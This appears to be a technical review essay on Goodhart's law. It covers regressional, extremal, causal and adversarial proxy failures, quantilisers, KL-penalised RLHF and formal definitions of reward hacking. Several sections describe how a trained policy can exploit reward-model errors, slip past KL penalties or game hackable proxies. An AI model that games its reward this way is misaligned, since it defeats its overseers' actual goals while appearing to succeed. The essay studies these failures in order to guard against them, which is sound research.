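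Most of these theorems assume independence, which Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has called implausible. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different circumstances. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more artificial smiling faces than human ones. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is normally worth having, but it might be worthless if the proposal had been written to manipulate the expert with superhuman skill. Kosoy doesn't expect such errors to behave like independent random noise. Kwa and colleagues themselves say that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

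Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption and study two cases. In the first, *G* and *E* together follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Let *a* be the variance of *G*, *b* the variance of *E*, and *c* their covariance, which is positive if better options tend to have larger errors and negative if better options tend to get scores that are too low. For a high cut-off *m*, the expected goal of the options that pass is approximately

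(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) × *m*

With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the slope is one half, as in the earlier example. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, it is 0.8 if *c* = 0, about 0.71 if *c* = 1, and 1 if *c* = −1. A negative covariance raises the slope here because better options tend to be underrated, so one that still scores high must be very good.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that *G* varies more than *E*, which guarantees that the slope is positive. Without this assumption, the slope can be negative. It is −1/6 when *a* = 1, *b* = 9 and *c* = −2. But the covariance between *M* and *G* is *a* + *c*, which is −1 here, so the score was negatively related to the goal from the start, and nobody who had checked the data would have chosen it as a proxy.

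This shows that the good result doesn't require independence. But it doesn't answer Kosoy's concern that the relation between score and goal changes outside the range where people chose the proxy. In a two-dimensional bell curve, the same straight-line relation holds at every score, so no choice of *a*, *b* and *c* can represent such a change.

In the second case, the goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error follows a power law in which very large errors occur almost only when the goal value is tiny. As the cut-off rises, the expected goal value falls towards 0, its minimum, which is a strong failure even by the 2025 definition.

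When errors depend on the goal, a heavier tail need not be worse. In this example, the expected goal falls faster as the cut-off rises if the error's tail is lighter. At a cut-off of 100, the expected goal is about 0.0001 when the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*², and about 0.000001 when that chance is 1/*x*³.

The strong result rests on this one dependence, constructed so that large errors are linked to poor options. It shows that such a failure is possible but does not establish how common it is. Majka and El-Mhamdi also leave open what happens when the goal itself is heavy-tailed and errors depend on it. They answer Kosoy's objection only in part, because they show that dependence can matter a great deal but not which kinds of dependence real proxies have.

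El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more worrying example, in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value. But the error's tail gets heavier as the options get worse, and this is enough to make the expected goal fall without limit as selection becomes stricter. Checking the error's average and variance would not reveal the problem.

Light tails do not guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues start with a goal of variance 1 and an independent bell-curve error of variance 4, for which the expected goal grows without limit as the cut-off rises. They then remove the error for every option whose goal value is below −1 or above 1, which makes the score perfect for the best options. At a cut-off of 10, this change lowers the expected goal from about 2.1 to about 0.6. The best options no longer have errors to lift them over the cut-off, so mediocre options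 with large errors take their places.

Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the expected goal in this example. It should be 1, because the mediocre options with the highest goal values need the least error to pass the cut-off, and raising the cut-off increasingly favours them. Their point still holds, since the goal still stops growing. They conclude that success with light-tailed errors can depend on the best options being overrated as much as the ordinary ones.

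Tail thickness is therefore enough to predict the result of heavy selection only when errors are independent. Otherwise, the result depends mostly on how good the options with the very largest errors are. If they are ordinary, heavy selection wastes effort and loses what milder selection would have gained, and if they are terrible, it does harm.

### Whether milder selection is enough

When extreme selection is the problem, selecting less can help. In the example with rare large errors, stopping at 100 options gives a much better result than going on to 10,000. But this requires knowing when to stop, and the score doesn't show that because it keeps rising throughout.

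Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit selection that comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a *quantiliser*, which starts from a distribution of actions that people have some reason to trust, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. The quantiliser ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as *q* shrinks towards zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

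If *q* is 1%, the quantiliser chooses only from 1% of the trusted distribution, so no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was. This guarantees that the expected harm rises at most 100-fold, whatever harm the actions may cause and however badly the proxy measures it. In general, the limit is 1/*q*. According to a comment in *Explained simply quantilizers*, Taylor's optimality theorem shows roughly that no other method can do better if all people know about the true harm is that the trusted distribution keeps it within some limit on average.

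In the example with rare large errors, one option in 1000 is an error, and the errors all rank at the top. With *q* = 1%, the quantiliser has a 10% chance of picking an error, which is exactly 100 times the original chance. The other 90% of the time it picks a very good option, so its expected *G* overall is about 2.4. This is slightly better than the best result from taking the highest score, about 2.3, which also required searching the right number of options. But with *q* = 0.1%, the top fraction consists entirely of errors and the expected *G* is 0, so someone still has to choose *q* sensibly.

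The guarantee is also relative. It allows up to a hundredfold increase in expected harm over a random choice, which is acceptable only if the original harm was very small. The example so far has assumed that an erroneous pick is no worse than a random one. If each erroneous pick instead did 50 units of damage, a random choice would do 0.05 units of damage on average and the 1% quantiliser would do 5, which is more than its gain of 2.4.

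MIRI cautions that quantilisation depends strongly on the choice of trusted distribution and works badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. It also works badly for repeated choices. If a 1% quantiliser makes two choices in a row, a particular pair of actions can become 10,000 times more likely than under the trusted distribution, and with three choices the factor is a million. A quantiliser can therefore carry out an unlikely plan of several steps even if each step stays within its limit.

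Developers of language models commonly use a different restraint. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they first fit a *reward model* to people's judgements of a language model's outputs, then train the language model to score highly on it. To keep it from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty, so that training aims at a high value of

(average reward) − β × (KL divergence from the original model)

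where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model is accurate enough for outputs like the original ones.

Kwa and colleagues prove that penalising KL divergence from the original model does not protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies (ways for the model to behave) have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. This result doesn't assume that the error and the goal are independent. If the heavy tail comes from the error and the goal is light-tailed, these policies achieve the goal no better than the original model does.

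For example, suppose the chance of a reward above *x* is 1/*x*³ under the original model, so that rewards above 10,000 occur once in a trillion outputs. Suppose training makes them occur once in a thousand outputs and otherwise changes almost nothing. The average reward rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, compared with 0.43 for taking the best of three outputs. If training instead makes rewards above a million occur once in 100,000 outputs, the average rises by the same 15 and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. In that case, 99,999 outputs in 100,000 are the same as before, so training has had little chance to improve performance on the goal.

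This trick doesn't work if rewards follow a standard bell curve. Raising the average by about 1 through rewards above 10 then requires a KL divergence of 5 nats, and doing so through rewards above 100 requires 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues show that with light tails, a limit on the KL divergence limits how far the average can move. If the errors are also independent of the goal and the goal has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes the goal's value grow without limit.

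The quantiliser and the KL penalty therefore limit different things. A 1% quantiliser cannot make any output more than 100 times more likely. In the first example above, training made outputs with huge rewards a billion times more likely. The KL divergence uses only the logarithm of that ratio, about 21, and gives it a weight of one in a thousand. The *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the ratio itself, would be about a million here, so a penalty based on it would be much harder to evade in this way.

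Capping the reward also rules out the trick, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can cause other problems. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so a capped reward would penalise a trading program no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which could allow the goal to improve. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. For the larger model, they searched for text with an unusually high reward. If 1% of a policy's outputs were the best text they found, its divergence would be over 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. However, these models were small by later standards, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

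However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that training against a reward model eventually lowers performance on the true objective, which should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues consider whether the reward models in those experiments were heavy-tailed, but they think it more likely that the errors depend on the goal. Training for a high reward may produce features in the text that the reward model overrates and that people dislike.

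## Trading away what the measure leaves out

An accurate measure can still lead to a bad result if it covers only part of what people want. Suppose a school raises its reading scores by replacing music lessons with extra reading lessons. The children do read better, but the authority also wanted them to learn music, which the test does not cover. Retesting the children would not reveal the loss, because the scores are correct.

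### A proxy that mentions only some features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of loss. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each *feature* the principal values. More of any feature is always better but uses more resources, so the principal can't have a lot of everything. Each feature has a floor, its lowest possible value. The principal gives the agent a proxy that depends on only some of the features. The agent may move in any way through the states that the resources allow, as long as the proxy eventually gets as high as it can.

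The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming), gives a small example with two features, *x* and *y*, which could be happiness and beauty. The goal is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below 0, and the affordable states are those with

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best feasible state has both features at about 3.32, which gives a goal value of 6.64. Suppose the proxy is *x* alone, because beauty is hard to measure. The highest feasible *x* is about 4.25, but reaching it means cutting *y* to 0, so the goal value is also about 4.25.

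Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises this. If full optimisation of the proxy settles on some state, every unmentioned feature is at its floor in that state. To see why, suppose *x* had reached 4 while *y* was still 2, which uses the whole budget of 20. Cutting *y* to 1 frees 2 units of budget, enough to raise *x* to 4.17, so the proxy had not yet reached its maximum. The same argument works for any unmentioned feature still above its floor.

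The argument assumes that the agent can turn every saving into a higher proxy score, which isn't always true. A school that closes its music room but can't sell the piano or retrain the music teacher may not raise its reading scores. The theorem also doesn't show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it could even be the best available.

### When the goal ends up lower

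Their second theorem gives a condition, which Neth calls Compactness, for severe losses. It requires that, for any chosen level of the goal, the states that are at least that good and within the budget form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the floors. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exceed the budget or make the world worse than the chosen level.

If Compactness holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy can make the goal arbitrarily low, provided a feature the proxy omits can fall far enough. In the example, if *y* can fall to −10, the agent raises *x* to 4.32, only 0.07 more than before, and the goal falls to −5.68. If *y* can fall to −100, the goal falls to about −96.

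Compactness fails if trading one feature for another never stops being worthwhile. Neth's example has a budget of *x* + *y* ≤ 5, a goal of *x* + 2*y* and a proxy of *y*. Each unit of *x* that the agent gives up allows one more unit of *y*, which adds twice as much to the goal. If neither feature can fall below 0, the agent ends with *y* = 5 and a goal value of 10. If *x* can fall to −10, the agent ends with *y* = 15 and a goal value of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect losses when each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the last or uses more of the budget, a condition that seems fairly common.

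Neth argues that Compactness is too weak to explain why pursuing a proxy does harm. His example satisfies it, yet an agent that starts at *x* = 2 and *y* = 2 raises the goal from 4 to about 4.25. The floor at zero prevents a larger loss of *y*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list a low floor among their conditions, but they write that the results will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit". With fixed floors the results can't be unboundedly bad, because no state is worse than the one with every feature at its floor.

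Neth also argues that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every goal that has a worst possible value. If a goal has a minimum value, every state meets that minimum, so the set in the definition contains everything the budget allows. That set is unbounded, so it isn't compact, because features can be lowered indefinitely without using any of the budget.

To show that this exclusion is a mistake, Neth replaces the goal *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^−(*x* + *y*)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all the states in the same order. Pursuing *x* from (3, 3) still leads to the same corner and lowers the new goal from 0.998 to 0.986. But Compactness no longer holds, so it can't be what makes the proxy fail, since only the scale of the goal has changed.

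Neth proposes two other conditions.

- *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every affordable state that maximises the goal, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned feature is above its floor at the start, and every affordable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start.

Full optimisation leaves every unmentioned feature at its minimum, by the first theorem. Minimal Balance then implies that the agent will miss the best outcome, and Actual Balance implies that the outcome will be worse than the starting point. The table compares two starting points in Neth's example, assuming the agent uses spare resources to raise *x* before it cuts *y*.

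| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Balance | Holds | Holds |
| Actual Balance | Holds | Fails |
| Goal at the start | 6 | 4 |
| Highest goal on the way | 6.58 | 6 |
| Goal at the end | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Shortfall from the best state | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Loss compared with the start | 1.75 | −0.25 |

Neth calls the last two rows the *ideal* and *actual proxy loss*. The ideal loss is the most it would be worth giving up to learn the true goal and pursue that instead, which here is 2.40. From (2, 2), using the proxy still beats doing nothing, even though the agent loses most of what it gained on the way.

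Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The first theorem shows that the neglected feature will reach its minimum, and Actual Balance is the condition that any such outcome is worse than the present. The condition is still useful because it gives people something specific to check. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department could still gain if its papers became slightly less significant, but if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers would make up for it. This is plausible for research, but it has to be argued separately for each proxy.

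All these results describe only where optimisation ends up, not how soon the goal's value starts to fall. Neth accepts that pursuing a proxy often helps in the short run.

### Why the starting point matters

The agent that started at (3, 3) lost more because somebody had already brought that world close to the best attainable state. This suggests that earlier progress towards the goal is one of the conditions for harm.

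The traditional illustration is a Soviet nail factory that receives credit for the number of nails it makes. The value of its output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. A mould chosen at random might well produce giant, useless nails, and a smaller mould would then improve both the number and the size. But managers have usually already made the improvements that made nothing else worse. After that, the factory is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that it can't improve on one dimension without getting worse on another. Making more nails then means making smaller or weaker ones.

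The proxy can still be a good guide to some decisions. Buying another machine affects the value of the output only by increasing the number of nails, so the nail count is a sound basis for deciding how many machines to buy. It is a bad basis for choosing the mould, which also affects the nails' size.

If the starting state is Pareto-optimal, increasing the measured quantity must reduce something else, but the goal may still rise. In Neth's example, the state with *x* = 1 and *y* = 4.17 uses the whole budget, so any increase in *x* reduces *y*, but the goal rises from 5.17 to its maximum of 6.64 before falling to 4.25. If *x* mattered three times as much as *y*, so that the goal were 3*x* + *y*, pursuing *x* from the same start would raise the goal from 7.17 to 12.74. With Neth's original goal, harm begins at the first step if the starting state uses the whole budget and *x* is already at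 least 3.32, its level in the best state. A crude target is therefore more dangerous for a school that already balances its aims well than for one that has neglected what the target measures.

### Proxies that understate the benefit

*The reverse Goodhart problem*, a forum post by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, questions the usual assumption that when a proxy and a goal diverge, the goal does worse. Armstrong grants that, by definition, pursuing a proxy can't achieve the goal better than pursuing the goal itself. But it doesn't follow that the goal must grow more slowly than the proxy and eventually fall.

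He shows this by constructing a second goal. Suppose a proxy *U* has the usual Goodhart problem with a goal *V*, and define *V*′ as 2*U* − *V*. With some invented values:

| Proxy *U* | Goal *V* | Goal *V*′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |

At first the two goals, *V* and *V*′, are indistinguishable. As the proxy rises further, *V* falls behind it and *V*′ gets ahead of it by the same amount, so someone whose goal was *V*′ would get more than they expected from the proxy.

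Several commenters thought this was cheating, because *V*′ has the proxy built into it. If *U* is GDP and *V* is human flourishing, *V*′ is twice GDP minus human flourishing, which nobody wants. Armstrong replied that the relation is symmetrical, since *V* is also 2*U* − *V*′. He argued that if people expect the ordinary problem and not the reverse one, they must be relying on knowledge of human values specifically. One commenter suggested a more modest version of the law: a correlation in familiar circumstances is not by itself a reason to expect the same correlation in unfamiliar ones. *V*′ is an exception because its formula contains *U*, which is a reason to expect the correlation to continue. The commenter also expects an ordinary goal to fall eventually, because it drifts back down to its average once the correlation breaks. That would undo earlier gains, but it gives no reason for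 the goal to end up below its average.

Another commenter suggested a goal that illustrates Armstrong's point without the artificial construction. Suppose a player has ten hours to practise a game and spends *X* hours on an expert strategy and *Y* hours on a beginner's one. The results are worth *X*² + *Y*, and the proxy is *X*. The results are worth 10 when *X* = 1 and *Y* = 9, 22 when *X* = 4 and *Y* = 6, and 100 when the player spends all ten hours on the expert strategy.

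The feature the proxy leaves out has fallen to its minimum, as it must under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, yet the goal is at its maximum. Minimal Balance fails here because the best state neglects the beginner's strategy completely. This example differs from Neth's in that each extra hour of expert practice is worth more than the last. The usual pessimism about proxies depends on the opposite assumption, that returns diminish and a neglected feature becomes relatively more valuable as it gets scarcer. That is probably true of most things people care about, but it doesn't follow from the use of a proxy.

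Armstrong's natural example is less convincing. He suggests that someone who cares about average welfare, and who uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy, would have the reverse problem. But helping the worst-off can be expensive. Suppose two people share a budget of 20, and a unit of welfare costs 10 for one of them and 1 for the other. If they start with 1 and 10 units, the average is 5.5. Maximising the welfare of the worst-off gives each person about 1.8 units, so the average falls by two-thirds.

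### Changing the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider agents that leave the features the proxy omits as they are. In Neth's example, an agent that starts at (2, 2) and holds *y* at 2 can still raise *x* to 4. The goal's value is then 6 instead of 4.25, because raising the proxy while *y* is fixed also raises the goal. It is difficult to get an agent to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down.

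They also consider principals who change the proxy as the world changes. A feature's *sensitivity* is how much the goal gains from spending a little more of the budget on that feature. The principal should name the features that are currently most sensitive, and replace them when others become more sensitive.

The paper's main example is a website that recommends content. The goal is the sum of four features (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community), and the squares of their values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and the other two features at 6, a total of 16. A small increase in revenue or engagement then uses up a third as much of that limit as the same increase in diversity or well-being, so a proxy made up of revenue and engagement is the right choice. Pursuing it efficiently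 raises the total to 20, with all four features at 5. If the site keeps pursuing the same proxy, revenue and engagement rise to 7.1, diversity and well-being drop to zero, and the total falls to 14.1.

(Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this example meets the conditions of their second theorem, but it doesn't quite. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The total therefore stops falling at 14.1, however low the floors are.)

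The method guarantees improvement only if the agent doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the principal to react. Neth's more basic objection is that the principal has to know how sensitive the goal is to each feature, and people use proxies because they can't measure this.

He prefers a simpler rule, under which people pursue the best proxy they can construct, stop when things start getting worse, and look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether the goal is rising or falling. He admits that even this can be difficult, because the damage may appear late or have some other cause, such as a natural disaster. If the goal falls from the first step, the rule's only protection is that the losses stop once somebody notices them.

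### Proxies that are safe to pursue

Researchers in reinforcement learning have asked whether a principal could choose a proxy that never needs such supervision. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *hackable* if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward.

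"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy omits two rooms and rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy omits only the kitchen, the robot can't do better on the proxy while doing worse on the true reward.

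This safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another robot always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic nine times in ten. It averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, although the second earns nearly twice the true reward.

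Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is available, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and trivial cases where one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a sum in which each reward is weighted by how often the policy earns it. Random policies can adjust these frequencies by tiny amounts, so for any other proxy, some small adjustment raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't prevent this.

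Skalse and colleagues claimed that a finite list of policies, by contrast, always allows a non-trivial unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable (2026)* corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies don't all lie on one straight line when plotted by how often they visit each situation and take each action there. The paper proves a similar impossibility result that also covers agents exploiting errors in a model of the world, and finds no corresponding exception for finite lists.

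Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if training would never lead from one to the other. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of safety, but does not establish how often pursuing an imperfect proxy does harm.

### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this question in small simulated worlds. Some were grids, with or without a cliff, that an agent crosses to reach a corner. Others had random or branching connections between states. In each world they drew two rewards at random and treated one as the true reward. They mixed the two in different proportions to produce ten proxies, ranging from close to the true reward to almost unrelated to it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing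 pressure, from nearly random behaviour to the best policy for that proxy.

The true reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 results, meaning that it ended below the highest point it had reached. Karwowski and colleagues call the effect common but not universal. Most results showed no drop, even though many of the proxies were poor. But real designers don't choose proxies by mixing random rewards, so the figure can't be used to estimate the risk for their proxies. Even after a drop, the true reward can end higher than it began.

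Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates show how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points form a solid with flat sides. A reward corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. Training starts with a policy inside the solid and moves it in the proxy's direction. The true reward rises too if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of movement.

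Eventually the path hits a side of the solid and slides along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If this new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward, the true reward falls from then on.

A two-dimensional version of Neth's example shows both stages. Let the goal be *x* + *y* and the proxy *x*, with a budget of 2*x* + *y* ≤ 12 and a start at (2, 4). Training first increases *x* alone, moving at 45 degrees to the goal's direction, and the goal rises from 6 to 8. At (4, 4) it reaches the budget line and moves along it, giving up two units of *y* for each unit of *x* gained. This direction is 108 degrees from the goal's, and the goal falls back to 6 at (6, 0).

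More pressure makes a drop more likely because each new side slows the proxy's progress. As the path turns further from the proxy's direction, it can also turn further from the goal's.

Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop training. The principal estimates the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. If the proxy's direction has length 1, training should stop when the proxy gains less than sin θ per unit of distance moved. In the flat example, θ is 45 degrees and sin θ is 0.71. The proxy gains 1 per unit of distance before the budget line and only 0.45 along it, so training stops at (4, 4), where the goal is highest.

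In their experiments this rule prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. This is because it has to allow for every true reward within the angle θ, and most of those might still be rising when it stops. In the flat example, the goal could have been *x* − *y*, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy. Stopping at (4, 4) would then have left the goal at 0, when continuing would have raised it to 6. If the principal's estimate of θ is too small, the guarantee fails. Unlike Neth's rule, which requires people to notice when the goal is falling, this one requires them to know in advance how far wrong the proxy could be.

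### Judging a proxy by ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider Skalse and colleagues' definition too restrictive to be useful. They start from the observation that designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in the behaviour they have in mind. For example, when people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed looks like a reasonable reward for self-driving cars that share the road with them.

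Their definition therefore depends on a *base policy*, such as normal human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The proxy is hackable if optimising it produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. The correlation requirement excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and the comparison with the base policy separates harmful results from mediocre ones.

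The proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy in four tests: simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In all four, optimising the proxy without restraint reduced the true reward below the base policy's level.

Laidlaw and colleagues then added a penalty for departing from the base policy. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when the penalty uses the chi-squared divergence. The more strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward, the weaker the penalty can be. Their penalty compares how often the trained and base policies reach each situation and take each action there, whereas the usual KL penalty for language models compares only their choices of action. This matters because a small change in action can have large consequences, as when a driver turns the wheel slightly on a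 bridge. In their experiments, penalties based on the situations reached led to a higher true reward in every environment than penalties based only on actions.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)* later adopted the definition, which it describes as less strict than Skalse and colleagues', and used it to prove that, under the paper's assumptions, a proxy corrected with feedback is not hackable.

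Under this kind of definition, whether a policy counts as hacking depends on the base policy. With the starting points in Neth's example as base policies, pursuing *x* from (3, 3) counts as hacking and pursuing it from (2, 2) does not, although both end with *x* at 4.25 and *y* at zero. A principal who judges an agent against poor earlier behaviour may therefore find nothing wrong, even if the agent has given up everything the proxy left out.

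## Failures where nobody pursues the measure

A reading test taken on paper can go out of date as children move to screens. If this is the same failure as teaching to the test, Goodhart's law doesn't require optimisation. One way to find out whether it is the same failure is to identify the minimum needed to produce each of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms.

### Selection, drift and intervention

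*Regressional* failure requires only that a score reflect luck as well as quality. If luck and quality follow independent bell curves of equal spread, luck accounts on average for half of the top school's lead over the average score. The same is true of a school that the authority draws by lottery and that happens to have the same score. A high score therefore overstates a school's quality on average, whether the authority picked the school for its score or at random.

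The school with the top score has usually been lucky, so its score systematically overstates its quality. If schools were picked by lottery, good and bad luck would average out over many draws. Schools therefore regularly fall short of their scores only when they are selected by those scores, but picking once from a ranking is enough to cause this.

The definition in Mateusz's post would exclude even this case. Under that definition, something is a Goodhart failure only if people who learned the facts would see that they should have acted differently, and an authority that learned its scores were half due to luck would still pick the top school.

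*Extremal* failure requires only a change of conditions. Suppose a valley had 400, 500 and 600 mm of rain in three ordinary years and harvested 16, 17.5 and 18 thousand tonnes of grain. A straight line fits these figures well and predicts about 21 thousand tonnes for a year with 900 mm. But the harvest follows a curve that turns down after 600 mm, so the wet year yields 13.5 thousand tonnes. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mistake "model insufficiency". Here the weather, rather than selection as in their account, moved the measure out of the familiar range.

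A measure can also fail at ordinary values. In a primary school, children with larger feet read better because they are older. The relation disappears among nine-year-olds. A head teacher who used shoe size to form reading groups would do fairly well with mixed-age classes, but no better than chance after the school switched to single-year classes. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this pattern, in which a shared cause (here, age) links the measure to the goal, and compare holding that cause fixed to a change of regime.

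*Causal* failure needs one intervention, which may be unrelated to the measure. Suppose the authority uses library loans to judge how much children read, and a charity gives every child ten books. The children read more but borrow less, so the authority wrongly concludes that reading has declined. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal kind for actions by the regulator, which would exclude the charity. But the children's reading and the loan figures would have been the same if the authority had given away the books itself.

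### Mechanisms and the processes behind them

Fronsdal's *A Model of Goodhart's Law* divides causal failures by what caused the change. In the model, an agent's settings and outside conditions together determine both the proxy and the goal, through any number of intermediate variables. A failure is possible when raising one of these variables raises the proxy but lowers the goal or leaves it unchanged, or the reverse. Fronsdal calls the mechanism *tampering* if the agent's settings can affect the variable and *generalisation* if outside conditions can, but the formal condition is otherwise the same.

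One of Fronsdal's examples of generalisation is a program that learns to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is always in the upper right corner, so going there is a good proxy for finding it. In testing the cheese can be anywhere, so the proxy is no longer reliable.

The formal condition is very easy to meet. A good night's sleep before a reading test raises a child's score without improving their reading much, so almost any realistic test has a potential generalisation mechanism. The condition identifies where the relation between proxy and goal could break, but it doesn't show that the relation will break.

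Fronsdal distinguishes these mechanisms from the processes that bring them about, and names two such processes. In the *naive* process, an agent honestly tries to raise the proxy, but one of the mechanisms undermines the effort. In the *adversarial* process, an agent with a conflicting goal deliberately exploits a mechanism. He removes the adversarial kind from the list of mechanisms because an adversary can use any of the others.

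The children's move to screens is a case of generalisation, but neither of Fronsdal's processes describes it, because no agent is trying to raise the scores. He allows that there may be other important processes, and an obvious addition would be change unrelated to the proxy.

### When the optimiser is somebody else

*Adversarial* failure needs an optimising process, since an adversary is by definition pursuing something, but the process need not belong to the person who holds the measure. Suppose the authority only files its test scores, while a newspaper prints them. An estate agent who wants higher house prices pays for practice papers at the local school. The authority's file becomes less accurate, although the authority put no pressure on anybody.

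In another case, which Manheim and Garrabrant present as a formula, the adversary influences the scores and leaves the selection to the holder of the measure. Suppose an employer hires by a test, and a political party wants its supporters to get the jobs. The party coaches supporters and spreads bad advice among opponents. This alone gets nobody a job, and the pool of applicants still contains as many opponents as supporters. But when the employer hires the high scorers, most of them are supporters, so the employer has unknowingly selected for the party's goal.

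The adversary doesn't need a mind either. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from early pregnancy. Mothers' bodies originally used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved to produce a mimic of it, which improved their chances of survival. Mothers' bodies then evolved to require more of the hormone, and embryos to produce more, until the amounts became enormous. Natural selection supplied all the pressure. Oliver Braganza, a co-author, makes the same point about peacocks in a University of Bonn interview about the paper, *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). Peacocks don't intend to cheat when peahens judge their tails.

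### The conditions for proxy failure

John and colleagues propose that such cases, from peacocks to school tests, are all the same phenomenon, which they call *proxy failure*. A "regulator", such as a government, a market or a population of peahens, rewards or selects "agents" according to a proxy. John and colleagues argue that pressure towards failure arises whenever two conditions hold.

- The proxy has consequences for the agents, through rewards or through selection.
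- The system is complex enough that some things raise the proxy without serving the goal, or serve the goal without raising the proxy, or affect the two unequally.

The second condition explains why pressure on a proxy sometimes does no harm. Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week. An hour of reading lessons adds one point to the test score and one to reading ability, an hour of practice papers adds two points to the test score only, and an hour of stories adds two points to reading ability only. With six hours of lessons, two of papers and two of stories, each gains 10 points. If pay depends on the test, the teacher spends all ten hours on practice papers, and the test score gains 20 points while reading ability gains none. But if practice papers did not raise test scores, the teacher would spend all ten hours on lessons, and each would still gain 10 points.

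John and colleagues suggest that more complex systems are more likely to fail, but admit that nobody has rigorously tested this. They also expect proxies to get worse even when nobody optimises for them. People choose a proxy based on a limited set of circumstances, and the possible future ones are endless, so "even random change in a complex environment" should weaken the proxy's relation to the goal. Optimisation makes this worse because it favours the circumstances in which that relation fails. In colonial Hanoi, for example, officials paid for rat tails as proof of dead rats, and people started to breed rats.

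In the forum post *The Goodhart Game*, John_Maxwell (2019) imagines two programs that classify inputs, one right 99% of the time and the other 99.9%, with unrelated errors. If the answers are yes or no and somebody uses the second program to look for inputs on which the two disagree, the first is wrong on about 91% of those, compared with 1% of ordinary inputs. The search finds the first program's errors more often without changing the program.

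Maxwell thinks that deliberate attacks on a classifier and Goodhart's law have little in common beyond ordinary error and unfamiliar inputs. He may be right about where the errors come from, but someone relying on the first program would care a great deal whether it was wrong 1% or 91% of the time.
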